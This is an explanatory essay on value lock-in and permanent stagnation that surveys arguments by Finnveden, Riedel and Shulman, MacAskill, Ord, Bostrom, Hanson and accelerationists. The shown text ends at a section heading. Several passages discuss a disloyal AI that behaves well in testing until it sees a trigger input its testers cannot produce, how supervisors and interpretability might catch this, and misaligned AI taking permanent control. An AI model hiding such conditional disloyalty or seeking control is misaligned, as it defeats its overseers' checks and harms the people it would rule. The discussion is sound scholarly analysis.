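# Value lock-in and permanent stagnation: the irreversible futures that longtermists and accelerationists fear

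## What are the two fears?

Value lock-in and permanent stagnation are two ways the long-run future of civilisation could become fixed. In value lock-in, everyone with power comes to hold values from the same narrow set, and nobody with other values ever takes over. In permanent stagnation, technological progress stops and never resumes. Value lock-in worries mainly longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, while permanent stagnation worries mainly accelerationists, who want faster development of technology, above all AI, with few restraints.

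Longtermists fear, for example, a constitution that nobody can ever amend. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, describes this scenario in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. He assumes that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that one country, company or alliance dominates the world. Its leaders write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce that text, and design their robot soldiers and police to obey it. They can reload the original AGI at any time to check that later ones have kept the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. If the writers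 left out a procedure for amendment, people born ten thousand years later could still be living under the same clauses.

Accelerationists fear something more like a world authority that forbids new technology. Every state might hand control of research to one global body, whose officials stop approving anything new after a frightening accident. This body would have no outside rivals to push it to reverse the ban, as a single country would. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long paper on whether AGI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government took up firearms again, presumably because it feared a fight with well-equipped outsiders.

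### Who is afraid of what

Neither camp is uniform. Many longtermists focus on human extinction and give lock-in much less thought. MacAskill wrote his essay partly to answer people who think that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. Longtermists also don't object to permanence as such. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that enshrining some basic human rights for a very long time might be good, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold later. They write mostly about what AGI would make feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

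"Accelerationist" is an even looser label. It has older Marxist and far-right senses that aren't relevant here. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and treats technological growth as a natural process to speed up. Techno-optimists share the enthusiasm, often without the theory. The label can also include writers on the "great stagnation", who claim that technological and economic progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. These people don't all have the same worry. Someone can believe that progress has been slow for fifty years and still expect it to pick up next year. Only some of them, including the investor Peter Thiel, also fear a "one-world state" that would hold back progress permanently.

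An exact definition of permanent stagnation comes from Nick Bostrom, who is not an accelerationist but a philosopher whose work on existential risk underlies much of longtermism. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes. One is extinction, and another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defines technological maturity as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it more simply as the point at which all major technologies have been invented. A mature civilisation in Bostrom's sense could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

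Bostrom describes three routes to permanent stagnation. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, it might collapse and recover repeatedly, or progress might level off far below maturity. The third, which he calls "plateauing", matches the accelerationist fear. He did not think it looked imminent, given how fast technology and society were changing, but he suggested it could happen under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. This regime is the world authority discussed earlier, though Bostrom is not an accelerationist.

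By his definition, a civilisation that stops inventing because it has already invented everything has not stagnated, and neither has one that progresses slowly and takes a thousand years to reach technological maturity. So the great stagnation, even if it is real, is a slowdown, and someone would need a further argument to show that it could become permanent. Value lock-in can happen even to a technologically mature civilisation. If such a civilisation were stuck for good with terrible values, it would fall under a different heading on Bostrom's list, "flawed realization".

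### Two definitions of lock-in

The word "lock-in" causes trouble because people use it in two ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's long-term potential, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord warns that we might "get locked into a failed world with no way back". He sorts such catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes fixed, which could be one without humans, one without civilisation, or one with its civilisation intact but in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The *Value lock-in* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many longtermists publish, gives a similar definition, in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

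Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this approach because calling something impossible to change requires specifying who would change it and what options they have, which is often hard to do. They instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have any real probability.

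The uncertainty they have in mind is that of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If they meant only our own uncertainty, we could lock in the future just by learning more about it.

An invented example shows where the definitions part ways. A ruler has won control of the whole world and made one religion compulsory. She commands every soldier, and she could repeal the law tomorrow by signing a sheet of paper. She has also stopped ageing, she believes completely, and she never listens to anyone who doesn't. Is the religion's position almost impossible to change? For her subjects it is. For her it would take a minute. Ord's wording gives no verdict until somebody decides whose powers matter, and the decision gets harder if the ruler is an AI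 whose designers made it averse to certain changes. (Is it *able* to make them?)

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't need to address any of that. Suppose that before her conquest the observer gave twenty different creeds some real chance of shaping the world's laws a million years later, and that afterward the observer gives hers 99%. By their definition, lock-in has happened, whether or not she could sign the paper. MacAskill takes the same side in his Forethought essay. He thinks cases in which the powerful could change course but won't are among the central ones the term should cover.

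The same point applies to stagnation. The officials of a world authority could presumably lift their ban on new technology with one vote, but if the well-informed observer is nearly certain that they never will, the level of technology is locked in just as the religion is.

*AGI and Lock-in* also gives the standard definition of global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the paper also includes a version that ends sooner, provided that it lasts for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for arrangements that stay in place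 indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". He contrasts it with "dynamism", in which such arrangements change over decades, centuries or millennia.

The three authors admit that defining lock-in by uncertainty doesn't distinguish a hasty ruler who makes her first guess permanent from a society that has reflected at length and probably won't change its mind, but remains open to doing so. Most people would find the society much less frightening. Under this definition, extinction also counts as lock-in, which is logical but not how most people use the term. MacAskill notes that nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant", so there's no sharp line between lock-in and an ordinary event with long-lasting consequences.

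He therefore prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence", for effects that could easily have gone otherwise and that last a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He adds that these effects should change what we predict about the value of the far future. One of his examples is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still matter very far into the future.

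### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People in both camps call the things they fear irreversible, and the word covers at least three different things.

One is a loss that nobody can make good, such as a death. Bostrom's older paper *Existential Risks* calls death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence "terminal" for the person concerned. An outcome can be terminal for a person without being terminal for the species. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade would be terminal for the people it murdered, but the paper describes it as extremely horrible and yet "endurable" on the scale of humanity, because humanity could eventually recover.

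Some setbacks are only delays. If an invention comes twenty years late, people go without it for those twenty years, but everyone born later still gets it, and later work can make up some of the lost ground. On a cosmic scale, the loss from a delay can be very small. Distant galaxies recede beyond our reach every year, but *The Precipice* puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of what we could otherwise reach. A century of delay would therefore lose about one part in fifty million, while a civilisation that never left its planet would lose everything beyond it. Ord's figure measures only how much of the universe stays within reach, and leaves out the people who would have lived longer or better during that century.

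The remaining one is a state that never ends, such as the unamendable constitution or the permanent ban. Ord limits his book to losses of this kind. He excludes even a new dark age, though it would be terrible, because people could recover from it.

A single AI rule can raise all three. Suppose a government bans training AI models above a certain size for ten years, and one of the banned models would have helped chemists find a cancer drug. Some patients the drug would have saved die during those ten years, and repealing the rule later can't bring them back. The drug itself is only delayed. Chemists find it after the rule lapses, perhaps quickly if computers have improved, and later patients can take it.

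For the rule to produce a permanent state of affairs, the ten-year limit would have to disappear, every other country capable of training such a model would have to adopt the rule, and someone would have to enforce it against all later governments that changed their minds. A critic who says the rule will kill patients may well be right, but those deaths would not be evidence that the rule will last forever.

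The rule's supporters, too, might fear either that an untested model will cause a fatal accident or that its owner will use it to lock in his own values permanently. Evidence that the model could cause an accident does little to support the fear about its owner.

A temporary rule falls in between if it makes a permanent one more likely, for instance by creating an agency whose staff then press for a worldwide treaty. It helps somewhat to ask whether the observer who has seen millions of civilisations would see the range of likely long-run futures narrow noticeably on the day the rule passes. A ten-year rule in one country would hardly narrow it, but a worldwide treaty enforced by AGI might narrow it a great deal.

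Ord makes the further claim that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect its potential or probably lose it for ever. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, says this image rests on contentious assumptions: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity.

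MacAskill's estimate is more modest than his metaphor. In the Forethought essay he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century, which would leave about two thirds in 2100. He thinks most of that fall will come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. An accelerationist who fears a permanent ban similarly has to explain why nobody could ever lift the controls that governments might adopt in the next few decades. It is therefore unclear whether the two camps really believe that this century's decisions are final.

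## How could AGI make values or institutions permanent?

Rulers have tried to make their values permanent before. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, and he gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented this if he had had the power to enforce stability. Their paper provides most of the detailed case that AGI would give someone that power.

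They argue that people with AGI could store a detailed set of values without losing any of it, and could staff an institution with AI systems that keep acting on those values. If the institution already dominated the world, it could defend itself against anyone who wanted to end it for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They assume AI of roughly human ability, because they don't think the argument needs superintelligence. They also accept that developing stable enough systems could take a while after the first AGI.

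### Storing the values

People already pass their values on in writing, but a text leaves out most of what its author thought. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have said about dilemmas that new technologies create, because they didn't write down enough of their views. AGI would let people store a mind instead. A whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular human brain, could answer questions about its views in any amount of detail. If nobody manages to build one, an AGI could discuss edge cases with an institution's founders at great length and keep enough data to predict what they would have said about new ones. The values could be almost anything, such as making all decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion, or always doing what some group of people would have wanted.

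Files decay, and the standard remedy is to keep several copies. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of going bad in a given year, independently of the others. At the end of the year, a computer compares the copies and keeps the version that most of them share. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies have failed, and the chance of that is about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two failures, plus 0.01³ for three). With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.001%.

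Over a million years, however, five copies would almost certainly fail at some point. Eleven copies would have only about a 0.04% chance of failing in that time, provided that the computer replaces every bad copy each year. Fifteen would have about a 0.06% chance of failing over a billion years, so lasting a thousand times longer takes only four more copies. Something similar holds for computation. The paper cites results going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, in which the extra hardware per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

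All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of something that ruins every copy at once, such as a bug in the program that compares them. Then the file lasts at most about a thousand years on average, however many copies the institution keeps. Finnveden gave a simple example when a reader asked about leaving a hard drive alone for a billion years. Error correction can't help if the whole drive loses its magnetism, and he wasn't sure how hard it would be to design storage that doesn't age.

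The main proposed protection against accidents is to keep copies in many places, on Earth and eventually in space, and replace any that are destroyed. Large accidents are rare and usually easy to notice. Spreading copies protects against meteors and earthquakes, but less against a design flaw, because every site would have the same one.

### Staff who share the goal

Even perfectly preserved values have no effect unless someone acts on them. Until now, institutions have relied on human officials to do this, and officials nearly always want other things as well, such as survival, status or sex. With AGI, an institution could automate every task it needs to survive. But its founders would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and nobody has done that yet.

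The three authors think that founders who wanted lock-in would face an easier version of the alignment problem, because they would need to align only human-level systems, not vastly superhuman ones. Their systems could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could forbid everyone else from using faster, unaligned AI. That would leave time to study each system's reasoning. The AGI's values would not have to match the founders' perfectly, either. Founders might well choose an AGI that mostly shares their values and never needs a successor over a hundred generations of descendants who each depart from those values a little.

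"Aligned" sets a fairly modest standard here. An aligned system pursues the institution's goal at least as well as a very competent and motivated human would, and it may make mistakes but never deliberately undermines the institution. Occasional mistakes matter much less if everything important has a backup and no member of staff is trying to exploit weaknesses.

### Keeping the values from drifting

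Error correction protects data from damage, but it can't stop an AI system from changing its views as it learns, because learning is part of how the system is supposed to work. An AGI that acts in the world has to pick up new facts and habits. If its values are mixed up with its habits, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them. Its goals also depend on its concepts, so an AGI told to preserve democracy may keep the goal word for word while its idea of democracy slowly changes.

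*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could stay stable even if some of its AI systems changed over time. For routine jobs, the institution could repeatedly reset its AI systems to a saved state that it has already tested. Other jobs require more memory. An AI doing research may have to think about one topic for years, so copies that have spent much less time on that topic would check each new design before anyone used it.

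For important decisions, the institution could start up the original version of its AGI, or of its founder's emulated mind, which has had no chance to drift. But someone has to brief it first, and the briefing might sway it. Suppose the founder's law requires a prayer at sunset, and three thousand years later settlers ask what to do on a planet where the sun never sets. The institution could start up a hundred copies of the founder, give them the same facts in different orders, and let them argue. If nearly all of them agree, the institution can adopt their answer. If their answers depend on which fact each copy heard first, those answers reflect the briefing more than the founder's values, and the institution could fall back on a cautious compromise.

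Majority votes could also remove drift that is effectively random. AI systems with slightly different histories would each judge a question, and the institution would follow the majority. But correlated errors are a problem here too. An argument that persuades one copy of a mind will probably persuade the other ninety-nine, so a hundred votes may be little more reliable than one. The claim is only that voting removes random drift. For systematic drift, the proposal is to have copies that haven't heard the argument question those that have, and raise the alarm if a fair summary of the new view sounds like something they could never accept.

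Testing can also miss disloyalty. A disloyal AI might behave well until it sees an input that its testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The testers would take far too long to find the factors, but the AI could recognise them with one multiplication. The authors suggest supervising a system whenever such an input turns up, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They are very uncertain about how readable future AI will be, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop highly transparent AGI.

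As a last resort, the institution could keep its staff away from whatever unsettles them. It could ban the troublesome argument, then philosophy in general, and finally all technological progress, so that no unfamiliar situation ever came up. Even an incoherent set of values might last if nobody was allowed to think about it. The paper notes one exception to its claim. If all institutions that take philosophy seriously would eventually reach similar conclusions, for instance because some moral views are true, then only institutions that refused to do some of the philosophy could lock in whatever values they liked.

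### Holding off everyone else

The rest of the argument is about what the paper calls a "dominant institution", which already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Since AI systems do all its essential work, nobody could bring it down by going on strike. People would have to attack it, and it could assign a loyal AI to watch each of them.

Total surveillance would require much cheaper computing than was available in 2022. Renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing speed of a human brain, then cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one human-level AI watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. The authors cite past trends in which prices fell between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.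 At those rates, the annual cost would fall to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion after ten years. They also expect AGI to make the world far richer.

They doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, or an army that could rival its own. It would also have to stop anyone from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It probably wouldn't need to suppress ideas, because loyal AI staff wouldn't be open to persuasion in the way that soldiers and police are. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack could perhaps do worldwide damage in a very centralised world but not in a divided one. That would be another correlated failure, but one that an enemy would be trying to find.

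Natural disasters worry them less. They cite an estimate that a natural disaster has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. If that rate stayed constant, such a disaster would be more likely than not over a million years. But AI systems don't catch diseases, and the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks the sun for several years and kills crops. Machines with nuclear power could keep running during that time.

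### The things that ended earlier regimes

Nothing has lasted remotely that long so far, which is a reasonable ground for scepticism. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. The comparison shows only that change can end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do more to explain why it might. They examine four causes of instability in past states and ask whether each would still operate with AGI.

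The argument that AGI could make institutions permanent is strongest when applied to rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or decline to stop them. If loyal AI systems replaced these forces, such coups would no longer happen. An uprising without inside help would still be possible in principle, but the rebels would face a regime with far more AI systems than there are people.

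It also looks possible to stop rulers from ageing and dying of old age, either through medicine or because the rulers are AI systems. It is less clear how much longer this would make their regimes last. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, and one who didn't age would need protection from those as well.

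New technology changes which values do well. Farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity. The authors think these changes could stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it. They add that new technology might still create a conflict for a regime that has promised both to hold on to power and to respect its people's wishes. If the technology led the people to want it gone, the regime would have to give up one of those aims.

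Foreign intervention is the hardest threat to a lasting regime for AGI to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by being better off. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that a world government, or something close to it, would remove the foreign threat. It notes that world government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so the lack of one so far tells us little about whether one will form. AGI could replace disloyal soldiers, but someone would still have to unite the world to eliminate foreign rivals.

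### How confident are the authors?

"AGI and Lock-In" treats its claims about storing information and preventing disruption as solid, but is less sure about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned. It identifies no specific credible objection to total stability, but it can't show that it covers every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without any growth or new technology. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and would leave time for unpredictable physical events and encounters with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20%.

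These claims are about what is feasible, not what people will do. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change, but the paper gives some reasons why people might. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cumulative chance passes 60% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand. People of many political views might also agree to rule out certain catastrophes permanently, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation. This could lead them to start building the means for much broader control.

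### Lock-in without a world ruler

MacAskill accepts this argument in his Forethought essay and adds several ways values could last, some of which don't need a world ruler.

Parents have never been able to decide what their children will value, but MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. He also expects that parents may one day be able to do the same for biological children. A permanent dictatorship might then need no secret police, because its citizens could be designed to love their leader. Designing successors could also freeze the values of a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation builds the next to agree with it, even if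 no one ordered it to.

People might also edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no later evidence could change his mind, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove that it is sincere. Someone who makes himself want to obey a certain teacher, and want to keep that desire, has no motive to undo the change. MacAskill thinks that social pressure could make such edits common, as people give themselves a permanent horror of whatever views their community condemns. These edits would matter most in people who hold power for a very long time, and he expects the same technology to let them live indefinitely. He imagines Stalin being uploaded to a computer in the 1950s and copied into every post in the Politburo, the police and the army.

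Conquest might end too. In what scholars of international relations call "defence-dominance", holding territory is much easier than taking it. Past periods of defence-dominance ended when attackers found ways to overcome castles or trenches. MacAskill suggests that it could last indefinitely between star systems if they turn out to be very hard to invade. Whoever got a star system at the start could then keep it, so the future would depend heavily on how star systems were first allocated. Giving each one to whoever reached it first would favour the most powerful groups of the day, while an auction would favour the richest.

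He thinks this could come up surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research, because small, very fast spacecraft would need relatively little energy. Minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send them to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach. But the argument for permanence depends on star systems being easy to defend, and nobody knows yet whether they are.

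MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short hold on power becomes an indefinite one. The leaders of a new world government might at first be able to secure their position for only ten years, but they could use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. The scope of their control could also grow. A government might begin by keeping itself in office and only later make particular laws permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* presents much the same idea and adds that, at the outset, nobody would need all the resources or technology, or even need to know which values they wanted to make permanent.

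If this is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone can build an institution that lasts a million years. MacAskill suggests that it may already have passed. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI enforces those values, the founders will have steered the very long-run future. But many past rulers were secure for ten years and couldn't extend that to twenty, so the idea depends on AGI changing what rulers can do with the time.

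Rapid technological change could also contribute to lock-in. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI capable of doing research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arriving by 1935. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill expects leaders facing such rapid change to put in emergency controls, such as widespread surveillance, partly for good reasons like preventing attacks with engineered diseases. Those controls would then already be in place when the technology to make them permanent arrived.

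Based on this reasoning, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He presents the figure as his own view rather than a calculated result, so it mainly reflects how seriously he takes the mechanisms.

### Can AI values stay fixed?

The economist Robin Hanson raised an early objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that AGI could make lock-in possible because it could live for ever. Hanson replied that many roughly immortal things already exist, and they still change. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often shift a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". He also doubted that an AGI would keep its values isolated from everything else it learns.

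Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose paper came out two months later, mostly agree about the compartment. They think it might exist but don't assume it does. Their case rests on the resets, supervisors and consultations with the original version, which a city or a club doesn't have. A modern state can't ask its founders to rule on a hard case. This seems a good answer to the comparison with firms and nations, but it doesn't settle whether the procedures would work for millions of years, and nobody has tried them on anything like AGI.

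A more basic doubt is whether anyone can give an AI the values they intend. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that failure probably wouldn't leave a normal human world in which lock-in was impossible. If people kept building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI would more likely end up in charge. The only exception the paper mentions is if humans agree not to build or deploy very capable AI.

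This reply works well against someone who thinks the future stays open because alignment is too hard. If alignment failed, humans would have lost control for good. But the reply doesn't address the possibility that no advanced AI can keep any values fixed, whether its makers intended them or not. Misaligned AI might then rule while its values kept changing, and humans would lose power permanently without any value lock-in. To rule that out, the authors still need their methods against drift to work.

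### Would competition ever end?

Hanson also doubts that anyone would take over the world. He points out that biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. The only scenario he thinks could even remotely lead to a takeover is "foom", in which a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". This last point does little to weaken the case for lock-in, because *AGI and Lock-in* also places any such meeting billions of years away, and a lock-in of that length easily meets the paper's definition.

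"AGI and Lock-In" claims that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Eric Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber in December 2022, calls this condition close to assuming world peace. He finds it utopian to expect great powers under the stress of climate change to agree on such an institution.

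The paper assumes a single dominant institution to show that stability is possible at least in that case, but says that stability may require much less. It also suggests that AGI might make agreement easier. Rival states often fail to make a deal because neither can trust the other to keep it. If they could jointly design an AI that embodied their compromise and give it the military power to enforce it, neither would have to rely on the other's good faith. MacAskill has a similar idea for treaties, but each country would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which seems difficult for states that don't trust each other.

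One power could also unite the world without the others' agreement. MacAskill expects an explosion in AI research to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage, leaving one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. This route avoids Schliesser's objection but depends on the kind of rapid takeoff that Hanson doubts. However, the power that takes over could be a country rather than a lone AI. If both a grand bargain and a sudden takeover are implausible, the remaining possibility is defence-dominance, under which several powers could each keep their own territory and values indefinitely.

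Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats technology as if it made values uniform by itself. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also produced an explosion of new ones. He thinks longtermists who worry about rigidity should pay more attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. MacAskill's favourite example of an open, "molten" culture, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, comes from the Warring States period, when China was divided among rival states. The point about writing doesn't refute *AGI and Lock-in*, which says that AGI could preserve many different sets of values, but it suggests that politics will strongly affect whether one set wins.

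Some believers in lock-in admit that this part of the case is thin. Karnofsky calls his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, which he wrote in 2021, before Finnveden and his co-authors published. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its people are doing. He thinks technology seems least likely to remove competition between societies.

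Karnofsky still gives some reasons why competition might end. Whoever first automated research might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress over everyone else. The major powers might see this coming and divide the galaxy by treaty. Space settlements might also be easier to defend than to attack. Even if none of this happens, he thinks competition could make the future predictable in important ways by filling the galaxy with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings. Nobody would have chosen these beings' values, but they might be as hard to change as a dictator's.

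He says his broader view doesn't depend on lock-in, because even without it, this century could be our last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He is "far from confident" about lock-in, but treats it as a serious enough possibility to raise the stakes.

Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's proposals for preventing lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which a stable and safe world might spend centuries working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. He also raised the idea of international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson accepts that free competition might slowly make everyone's values alike, but on Overcoming Bias he guesses that this would happen much faster under central bodies strong enough to regulate competition. MacAskill calls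 the problem the "lock-in paradox", since preventing a bad lock-in may require locking in some institutions first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope for an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. They acknowledge that building it might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values.

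## Who fears permanent stagnation, and what do they claim?

Accelerationists broadly agree that slowing technology does harm, but they disagree widely about how long the harm would last. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is mainly concerned with people who die waiting for new technology. The economist Tyler Cowen has written about a slowdown of several decades that he expected to end. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears a world government that nobody could remove. He comes closest to describing a permanent freeze, though he has suggested that such a government would eventually fail.

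### Deaths during a delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He says AI could reduce harms such as car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire.

As in the earlier example of the cancer drug, nobody can undo such deaths, even if the rule that caused them is temporary. More people die the longer the delay lasts, so Andreessen has a reason to oppose a two-year pause and a much stronger one to oppose a fifty-year pause, without having to show that either would be permanent.

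He also names stagnation as an enemy. He thinks that without growth, people turn to zero-sum thinking and infighting, and their society eventually collapses. He is therefore predicting collapse rather than permanent stagnation.

Andreessen came closer to expressing a fear of central control in December 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings with Biden administration officials. By his account, they told him that the government would work closely with a few large AI companies and that start-ups had no future in the field, and they reminded him that the state had taken whole areas of physics out of public research during the Cold War. But he was describing one government's policy, and he has since acted as if voters can reverse such policies. In August 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started with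 more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

### Slowdowns that could end

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that American growth had slowed since about 1973 because the country had already picked its "low-hanging fruit". He meant free land, inventions that were fairly easy to make, and large numbers of bright children with little schooling. In the subtitle, he predicts that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better".

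He has since become more hopeful. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Over forty years, that would make an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been. In April 2025 he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he thought OpenAI's o3 model already was AGI, by a looser standard than being able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a human.

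J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has worked on nanotechnology, blames stagnation on people more than on nature. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), he points out that Americans' energy use per person rose for a very long time before levelling off in the 1970s. He thinks that regulation, lawsuits, centralised research funding and a cultural hostility to using energy held back nuclear power, private flight and nanotechnology. But he believes these technologies are still possible and have been delayed by decades.

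Whether stagnation could be permanent depends on which of these explanations is right. If the easy discoveries have run out, repealing rules won't make discovery easy again, but a new research tool such as AI might. If rules and attitudes are to blame, a country can change them, and its neighbours may overtake it if it doesn't. Hall's causes would produce a permanent halt only if they operated everywhere and nobody could remove them. Thiel's world state is meant to be a case where both conditions hold.

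### Growth as physics

The founding texts of effective accelerationism give little reason to fear permanent stagnation, although the movement might be expected to fear it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as "Beff Jezos" and founded the chip company Extropic, and a pseudonymous co-author set out the theory in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They borrow from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon and his co-author treat life, markets and AI as stages of the same process, and they write of following the "will of the universe".

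If that tendency were strong enough, permanent stagnation couldn't happen, because any society that stopped growing would lose ground to one that hadn't. But the tendency is far from a guarantee. Mars gets plenty of sunlight and, as far as anyone knows, has no life. If the laws of physics allow a planet with that much energy to stay lifeless, they presumably also allow a civilisation to stop inventing.

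If the laws of physics make this outcome inevitable, it is also unclear why anyone should campaign for it. Verdon thinks people can affect the pace, and in interviews he has warned against letting governments or a few large companies gain exclusive control of AI. That is a political worry, and thermodynamics does not settle how long such control would last.

### How Thiel came to fear a world state

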